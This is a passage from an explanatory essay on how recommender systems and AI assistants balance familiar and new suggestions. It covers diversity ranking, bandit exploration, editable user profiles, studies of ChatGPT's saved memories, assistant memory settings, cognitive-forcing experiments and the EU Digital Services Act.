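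Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is the relevance of item $i$, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is its similarity to item $j$ on the list, and $\lambda$ sets how much relevance counts compared with variety. The list is empty at first, so there is no penalty and the most relevant item is added first.

Suppose the assistant is choosing three dinners to recommend to the woman and sets $\lambda$ to 0.6. Her usual order has a relevance of 0.9 and goes on the list first. The table shows the remaining options, with invented numbers.

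| Option | Relevance | Similarity to her usual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dish from the same restaurant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| A dish from a new restaurant | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| A 15-minute recipe | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

The recipe comes second. If the other two options resemble her usual more than they resemble the recipe, their scores stay the same, and the new restaurant comes third. Ranking by relevance alone would have given her three takeaways.

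The result depends on choices that the woman never sees. If the designers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, the recipe drops off the list. If they measure similarity by ingredients, a home-cooked version of her usual dish counts as redundant, although cooking it would be a much bigger change than trying another restaurant. The formula also favors a satay full of peanuts for being different, so the assistant must remove unsafe dishes before ranking the rest.

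Users do not always prefer more variety. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) compared maximal marginal relevance with a new method designed to move further from users' histories. The new method's lists were more varied and unexpected, but those from maximal marginal relevance were considerably more relevant. When the researchers turned on exploration in their own system, simulated users preferred the exploratory lists 48.3% of the time in one setting and 37.7% in another.

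Another approach aims to match the balance of a user's tastes. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A calibrated list would contain about 70% romances and 30% action films.

A recommender that aims only for accuracy can easily leave out the action films. Suppose it knows only the 70/30 split and has to fill ten places. If the viewer has a 70% chance of wanting a romance each time, ten romances will be right seven times on average, while seven romances and three action films will be right only $7 \times 0.7 + 3 \times 0.3 = 5.8$ times.

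Steck therefore subtracts a penalty from the list's total score. If $p(g)$ is the share of genre $g$ in the user's history and $q(g)$ is its share of the list, the penalty is proportional to

$$C = \sum_g p(g)\ln\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}, \qquad \tilde q(g) = (1-\alpha)\,q(g) + \alpha\,p(g).$$

The small number $\alpha$ prevents division by zero when a genre is missing. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value of $C$ for different lists is:

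| Romances | Action films | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |

The first action film removes most of the penalty, so calibration is good at keeping a minor taste from disappearing. But its target is the past mix. If the woman cooked one dinner in 20 last year, a calibrated assistant would suggest one recipe for every 19 takeaways. If the assistant's own suggestions helped produce that ratio, calibration would preserve their effect too.

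A better target for her would be a mix she has chosen. She might say she wants to cook one dinner in five, and the assistant could then aim for an 80/20 split instead of matching her history. It would have to meet that target over several weeks, because three suggestions can't be split 80/20.

### Trying something uncertain

These ranking methods rearrange options the system can already score, but they don't help it learn about options it has rarely offered. Exploration helps it do this by sometimes offering something the system is unsure about. *IncVNM* (2026) describes how showing people more varied products can help the system learn more about their preferences, but may make the recommendations worse in the meantime.

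Researchers often treat the choice between familiar and new suggestions as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to choose between a machine that has paid well and others they have barely tried. A simple rule is to play the machine that has paid best so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Over 250 weeknights, an assistant using this rule would make about 25 random suggestions, however much it already knew about the user.

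Thompson sampling explores more when the system is less certain. Suppose the woman has accepted 160 of 200 takeaway suggestions and one of two recipes. Her acceptance rate for takeaways is very likely close to 80%, but her rate for recipes could be almost anything. Before each suggestion, the system randomly draws a plausible rate for each option and offers the one with the higher draw. If it begins by treating all rates as equally likely, it will offer a recipe about 11% of the time.

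If she then turns down three more recipes, the assistant will suggest one only about 0.2% of the time. That would be efficient if she disliked cooking, but a poor result if all three suggestions came after ten-hour workdays. Keeping separate counts for weeknights and free Sundays would help. The assistant would also need to learn whether she was glad she cooked, because otherwise this rule only learns which suggestions she accepts.

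The benefits of exploration are difficult to demonstrate. Companies usually compare two versions of a recommender by giving them to randomly chosen groups, and in these tests exploration often leaves engagement unchanged or lowers it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, argue that the tests miss a delayed benefit of exploration, which is helping good new videos find an audience. Both groups normally draw on the same videos, so a video that becomes popular through exploration in one group is also available to the other.

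The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users on a short-form video platform with billions of users. For instance, they could give 5% of users access to only 5% of the videos. One version of the recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Videos stopped qualifying for these places once they had received a set number of positive interactions. Over three months, about 50% more videos in this version went on to become very popular without them.

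Su and colleagues tested whether a larger supply of videos benefits users by hiding a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence that exploration helps, because they measured satisfaction with a model that predicts people's survey answers, and removing videos at random is not quite the reverse of discovering good ones.

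They then tested a form of Thompson sampling in the ranking system. It represents each pairing of a user and a video as a list of 128 numbers, $\phi$, and draws a score from a normal distribution:

$$\text{score} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\phi^\top\hat\beta,\ \sigma^2\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi\right).$$

The weights $\hat\beta$ give the predicted response, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall randomness. The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the pairings in the training data, so the scores of unfamiliar pairings vary more. A video with a mediocre predicted response can sometimes rank near the top if the training data contains few videos like it. Over six weeks, users responded positively to 1.25% more topics than a comparison group did, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

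This is good evidence that a platform benefits from trying new videos, but weaker evidence about personal habits. The system's estimates were more uncertain for new and unpopular videos, while they were about equally uncertain for active and inactive users, so it was mostly learning about the videos. The woman's assistant already has plenty of well-tested recipes, but it needs to find out whether she would cook one on a free evening.

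A recommender can also consider what the user wants from a particular visit. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes live experiments on YouTube with a system that distinguishes between wanting to explore and wanting something familiar. An assistant often has clearer evidence of which the user wants, because the user either makes a specific request or asks an open question.

Liang and Willemsen studied how long the effects of encouraging exploration last. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration and listening preferences* (2022), people used a tool for exploring a music genre in four sessions over six weeks. The researchers varied how closely the first playlist matched each person's existing taste. That playlist influenced the setting people chose in the second session, but the effect faded in later sessions as they explored in different directions.

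People's most-played tracks on Spotify also moved somewhat closer to the genre they had picked, though some might have listened to more of it anyway. These results suggest that the effect of a single nudge fades quickly, but that repeated exploration in a direction the person has chosen may have a more lasting effect. This is encouraging for someone who wants to cook more, although making dinner takes much more effort than trying a song.

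### In conversation and in speech

In conversation, a system can use what someone says as well as what they have chosen. *FacetCRS* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a film recommender that combines four kinds of information: the films and other things named in a conversation, the words people use, the conversation as a whole, and reviews of the films. Databases of related things and related words help the system find connections that a list of past choices would not show. Similarly, if the woman says she loved her friend's lentil soup, an assistant could find other simple dishes with the same ingredients, even though she has never cooked any of them.

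Zheng and colleagues tested the system on about 20,000 recorded conversations in English and Chinese. It recommended a wider range of items than earlier systems and was slightly more accurate. In the English conversations, its first choice was correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the best earlier system. They designed the system to counter a feedback loop that worsens as people keep talking to a recommender. The test doesn't include that loop, because nobody in a recorded conversation can respond to a new suggestion. One of their diversity comparisons uses the top 50 films, far more than an assistant would mention.

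*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes LERL, a system that recommends short videos in two steps. A language model picks the next categories based on those the user has already seen, to avoid repetition. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, then picks individual videos from those categories. After each session, the language model writes a short reflection on what seemed to keep the user satisfied, which it can draw on for later users.

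Xia and colleagues tested LERL on simulated users based on two datasets from real video viewers. Sessions with LERL averaged 17.2 steps on the first dataset and 16.4 on the second, compared with 14.4 and 13.3 for the best competing methods. But the team programmed the simulated users to leave sooner if consecutive lists repeated a category, so the test rewarded variety by design and can't show whether real people want it. On the second dataset, the simulated users also clicked less per step with LERL than with several other methods. "Long-term" here means a single session of up to 20 steps.

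The two-step design is still useful for an assistant. If the assistant chooses kinds of dinner before dishes, it can make sure that one of three suggestions involves cooking. It can then pick the recipe that suits her best, even though that recipe would probably rank below her usual takeaway in a single ranking.

The choice of those three suggestions matters more when the assistant speaks them. Yang, the computer scientist Lefkowitz interviewed, ran an experiment with colleagues in which 100 people received podcast recommendations either on a screen or by voice. People who heard the recommendations took longer, explored less and chose fewer of the less popular podcasts. Users may therefore be less likely to choose an unfamiliar option when they hear it than when they see it on a screen.

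The evidence on voice is otherwise thin. Yang's experiment was about choosing podcasts, not about an assistant that has learned about its user for a year. There is little direct evidence on what happens when an assistant speaks only one suggestion, or on whether people try an unfamiliar option more often when it comes first or last. Keeping spoken lists short and saying how the options differ seems sensible, but designers would need to test this with their own users.

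### What an unfamiliar option is for

Unfamiliar suggestions can annoy people. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines how much exploration makes a recommender worse for its users, and finds that people with short histories reach this point sooner. Unfortunately, they are often the people a system most needs to learn about. An assistant can limit the annoyance by including one unfamiliar option when the user asks an open question and none when the request is specific. If the woman turns down an unfamiliar recipe, the assistant should note the circumstances and not suggest another the next evening.

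Variety is useful when the assistant doesn't know what the user wants. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she wants takeaway and a 30% chance that she wants to cook. Three takeaways can include what she wants at most 70% of the time, while two takeaways and a suitable recipe could include it every time. Variety has no value in itself, though, since three different dinners that she dislikes are no better than three similar ones.

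People may also value an option they would not have thought to ask for. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study about recommenders, describes serendipity as coming across something by chance that feels fortunate, refreshing and enriching, and identifies "taste-broadening" as one form of it. A diversity score can show that a recipe differs from a takeaway, but not whether the woman would find it enriching.

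The most difficult objection is that encouraging people to try new things also steers them. A year of recipes could change a user's tastes just as a year of takeaways could, and designers who think everyone should cook could easily describe their own preference as exploration. The assistant can't avoid influencing the user, but it can follow what she says she wants. If she has said she would like to cook more, the assistant has that reason to suggest a recipe until she changes her mind. A general rule to promote unfamiliar food would still apply after that.

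When she asks on a Sunday what she might eat this week, the assistant could put her usual first, because that is easy to accept, and end with the recipe, so that it doesn't get lost in the middle. It should also say why it is suggesting the recipe and allow for the possibility that she has lost interest:

> "You could have your usual on the nights you work late. The new Vietnamese place nearby also has a chicken noodle soup that it lists as nut-free. If you'd still like to cook more, as you said in June, there's a nut-free lentil soup that takes 15 minutes and might suit an evening when you're home early. Do any of those sound good?"

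## What control, and what occasion to reconsider, should the user have?

A user should be able to read, in ordinary language, what an assistant has concluded about them and correct it, and their corrections should change the next suggestion. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now offer part of this. In tests of film recommenders, editing a written profile usually moved the suggestions in the right direction, but often only slightly. Many people never change their settings, so the assistant also has to work well for them and occasionally ask a question when the answer matters.

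### A profile short enough to correct

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the list of numbers that usually represents a user with a short written summary. It calls the summary's language scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. One program would write the summary from the person's ratings or other history, and another would rank items using only the summary. If the ranking program could also use hidden data, deleting a sentence from the summary might not change the recommendations, because the program could infer the same preference from the record of past choices.

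In one invented example, someone likes *The Piano* and *Star Trek* but dislikes *The Hangover*. The software infers that this person dislikes romantic comedies, and its suggestions include *The Waterboy*. The person explains that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies, and the new list includes *Roman Holiday*. The rating of *The Hangover* fits both explanations, and only the person knows which is right.

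Users can also make edits to express an aim they have not acted on yet. An earlier system that Radlinski and colleagues describe didn't allow this, because it built its sentences from templates and only let users remove parts of them. The woman who orders takeaway on weeknights could have deleted a line about her habit in that system, but she couldn't have added that she would like to cook.

A longer summary can hold more of these details, but it also takes more work to check. Radlinski and colleagues argue that people will edit their summaries only if doing so takes very little effort and they soon see better suggestions.

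Users also need a way to notice what a summary leaves out. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that uses profiles that a language model wrote from people's reviews. The average review gave four stars out of five, so the vast majority of the profiles contained only positive preferences. A profile like this might record that the woman loves noodles but omit her nut allergy. When users check their summary, the recommender should ask whether anything important is missing, as well as whether the existing lines are correct.

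### Do edits change the suggestions?

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested how editing a person's written profile changes film recommendations. A language model wrote each profile from 50 films in a person's rating history. The researchers then added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic, and compared how the software ranked the same 100 films before and after the edit. Half of the films fitted the topic. The 94 topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies, and the researchers tried each one on the profiles of ten people.

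They measured the change in AUC, which here is the chance that a random film on the topic ranks above a random film that isn't. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 moves the topic's films by one place on average. The table gives their results in places.

| How the software ranked films | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scored each film | Up 2.4 places | Down 1.3 places |
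| Similarity between the profile and the film's description | Up 3.2 places | Up 2.4 places |
| A language model scored each film, knowing which ones fitted the topic | Up 6.5 places | Down 8.4 places |

When a person edited their profile to see less of something, ranking by similarity gave them more of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even to reject it, makes the profile more similar to films about that topic. If a dinner assistant ranked dishes this way, telling it "no more takeaways" could lead it to suggest more of them.

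The language model moved the films in the right direction for 89 of the 94 topics when the edit was a request for more, and for 76 when it was a request for less. But some changes were tiny. Asking for fewer films in which the dog dies moved them down by about a twentieth of a place. The much larger changes in the last row suggest that the model often lacked information about which films fitted. For dinners, the software would similarly need reliable ingredient lists.

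Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence to it, possibly because the rewrite removed old statements that contradicted the new one. So when the woman says she would rather cook on Sundays, the software should also revise the line about her usual order.

The researchers used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and no human users made or judged the edits. They measured each edit only once, straight away. Over several months, software that keeps updating a profile from behaviour could write the old habit back in. To prevent this, the software could mark the lines the user wrote and ask before changing them.

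### What ChatGPT stores, and who decides

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the saved memories of ChatGPT users. Eighty participants obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the study. The data contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants.

In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no explicit request to save anything, such as "remember" or "add to memory". Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT decided on its own to save the information. Their keyword search could have missed some indirect requests, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

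GPT-4o, a language model, then labelled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, most often a desire, a category that included preferences, wishes and goals. One memory recorded that the user had "expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". ChatGPT therefore stores some wishes as well as habits, although the study can't show whether it later acted on them.

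GPT-4o also labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it. About 35% of participants had health information stored, although OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate because the researchers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels for personal data only 74% of the time.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this by how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A long history will contain many of those words by chance, and the figure drops to 47% when the comparison uses only the message that triggered the memory. In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, that another 14% followed logically,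 and that 9% had weak support or none. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

A small change in wording can make a request look like a lasting trait. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". If the woman asked which takeaways would suit an office party, an assistant could store that she likes takeaway. Keeping the original request beside the conclusion would make this mistake easy to spot.

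The researchers also built a tool that predicts which sensitive details a message could reveal and suggests a safer wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" This protects the user's privacy but hides the user's reason for asking. If the woman asked for easy recipes without saying that she wanted to cook more, the assistant would have less reason to suggest a recipe next week.

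### What users can see and switch off

The main assistants now have memory settings, which can vary by plan and region. The table summarises these settings as described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) and related help pages.

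| Assistant | What users can see | What they can change | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, saved memories and some of the sources behind an answer | Correct or delete entries, or mark a source as not relevant | All memory or, in some versions, only the use of past chats |
| Claude | What it remembers, topic by topic | Edit or delete any of it | Memory; storage of sensitive topics is off unless the user turns it on |
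| Gemini | Information they have asked it to save | Add, edit or delete entries | Saved information, learning from past chats and connected apps |

Amazon also lets Alexa users review and delete their voice recordings, but the recordings show what someone said, not what the assistant inferred from it.

ChatGPT has the same gap. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, while the details ChatGPT draws from past chats can change. OpenAI acknowledges that the memory summary leaves out some details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. The woman could therefore find nothing about takeaway in her summary and still get takeaway suggestions based on old chats.

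Some of the controls also do less than their names suggest. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. ChatGPT might stop naming the woman's usual restaurant but still leave out the same recipes as before.

Deleting something completely can take several steps. A ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps. If Gemini has remembered something from a connected app, Google tells users who want it removed to delete all the chats that contain it. The woman might have to delete a year of useful conversations to correct one conclusion about dinner.

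Switching memory off is simpler but less precise. Claude users can either pause memory or reset it, and Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* warns that a reset is permanent. Either choice would stop Claude from using its memory of the woman's takeaway habit, but also of her allergy and her wish to cook.

Privacy settings can create a similar problem. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects, including health concerns. If it treats a nut allergy as one, the woman would have to turn on storage of sensitive topics before Claude could remember it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that once this setting is on, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves something sensitive, but it doesn't go back to save what users told it earlier, so she would have to mention the allergy again.

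Memory can also affect which ads users see. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and shows them to some users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and memory can help select these ads if personalisation is on. Users can turn personalisation off, and personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users will get to choose before ads become personalised.

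OpenAI says that advertisers can't see users' chats or memories and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. An ad could still reinforce a habit. ChatGPT might suggest a lentil soup while an ad for a delivery service appears underneath, chosen partly because the woman orders delivery so often. Someone who wants to change a habit would therefore benefit from a way to stop it from being used to choose ads without deleting it from ChatGPT's memory.

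### Making people think before they accept

Being able to correct a profile helps only if something prompts the user to review it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

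In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Of the three forcing designs, one made people choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to ask for it. These three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
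|---|---|---|---|
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Found the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think helped them catch the AI's mistakes, but people who had no AI did far better on the cases the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people made the best swap about 41% of the time with forcing and 46% without. Forcing may therefore have led some people to reject good advice, though the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

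People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on a correlation: people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. That may be because they noticed its mistakes, which is a good reason to trust it less, and not because they disliked having to think.

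The researchers also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often the first group chose the best swap from 2% to 11%. The second group improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. On the easier task of finding the right ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Forcing may therefore help most people notice a problem, while those who enjoy thinking are more likely to find the best solution.

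This experiment is only indirect evidence about an assistant with memory. Its questions had correct answers, and each person used the system for about 15 minutes. The woman's usual takeaway is not a wrong answer in that sense, and she may react differently to a question in her first week with the assistant than in her fortieth. Still, the results suggest that showing people a suggestion first can stop them from working out their own answer. That is a reason to ask about someone's aim before making an open-ended suggestion.

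A developer could try the following prompts. The wording and timing are proposals that would need testing with users.

| Prompt | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an aim first | The user asks an open question | "Do you want this week's dinners to be quick, or would you like to cook?" |
| Explain that a suggestion rests on habit | The assistant offers the usual without being asked for it | "I'm suggesting this because you've ordered it most Tuesdays." |
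| Review the profile | Every few months, or after a major change | "I have three notes about your dinners. Would you like to check them?" |
| Add a short delay | The user is about to make a choice automatic | "This will repeat every weeknight from tomorrow. You can cancel it before then." |

The explanation in the second row should come from the record the software used to make the suggestion. A language model can write a plausible reason for a suggestion after the fact, and Lazar and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning is not yet a perfectly faithful account of how it reached an answer. If the explanation is wrong, the user will correct an entry that did not lead to the suggestion.

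The wording should also make every answer easy to give. "Are you sure you want takeaway again?" may make the woman feel guilty, and she might agree to cook just to end the conversation. The assistant should review a cooking habit just as neutrally, since people can tire of cooking too.

### Most people will leave the settings alone

The main objection to all of this is that few people will bother. Lazar and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that only a small minority of users typically adopt the controls that recommenders offer. Of the 65 people in Dash and colleagues' data for whom ChatGPT had stored memories, only 25 had ever explicitly asked it to change its memory. These were regular users with at least 100 conversations each. The study doesn't report how many people had opened their memory settings, so we can't tell how many had edited or deleted anything there.

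Frequent questions would not solve this problem, because people would soon start answering them without thinking. If the questions added 30 seconds to each of 250 weeknight orders, they would also take the woman about two hours a year, mostly on evenings when she was happy with her usual. A five-minute review every three months would take 20 minutes a year and could cover all of her recorded habits.

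Good defaults help people who never answer a question or open a menu, and they matter more because companies have already chosen some. Anthropic turns memory on by default in Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that learning from past chats would also be on by default. If the assistant's default were to include something outside the woman's usual choices whenever she asked an open question, she would hear about other recipes even if she had never seen her profile.

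Defaults can't replace controls, because a default that suits most people will be wrong for some, and the company that sets it may benefit from keeping people's habits as they are. A rarely used control can still be worth having, since someone with an inaccurate profile may need it only once.

The easiest control to use is probably the conversation itself. If the woman says "stop suggesting takeaway on Sundays", the assistant can do so and tell her what it has changed. Someone using a voice assistant in the kitchen could do this without finding a settings page. The assistant should also say whether the change applies only to this conversation or to later ones too.

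### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria for suggesting something and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several ways of ranking items, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranked items appear.

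Article 38 goes further for very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's preferences or behaviour.

Neither article gives users a profile they can edit. A platform could comply with Article 27 by explaining that past orders affect its suggestions, without showing the woman what it had concluded from her orders. Article 38 lets her avoid profiling, but she might then have to mention her allergy every time she asked for dinner suggestions.

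It is also unclear how far these rules apply to assistants. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit this definition well, so Article 27 probably doesn't cover most of what ChatGPT or Claude suggests. Article 38 can apply to an assistant's search feature if the Commission has designated that feature as a very large search engine. Even then, it is debatable whether a written answer counts, because the Act defines recommender systems as systems that online platforms use. The rules are more likely to cover an assistant that ranks products or posts within a designated shop or social network.

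The GDPR applies more clearly to assistants, because its right of access covers personal data whether or not the service is a platform. The participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, including their saved memories. The woman could use it to find out what an assistant had stored about her, though she might have to search a year of exported conversations to find the line about takeaway.
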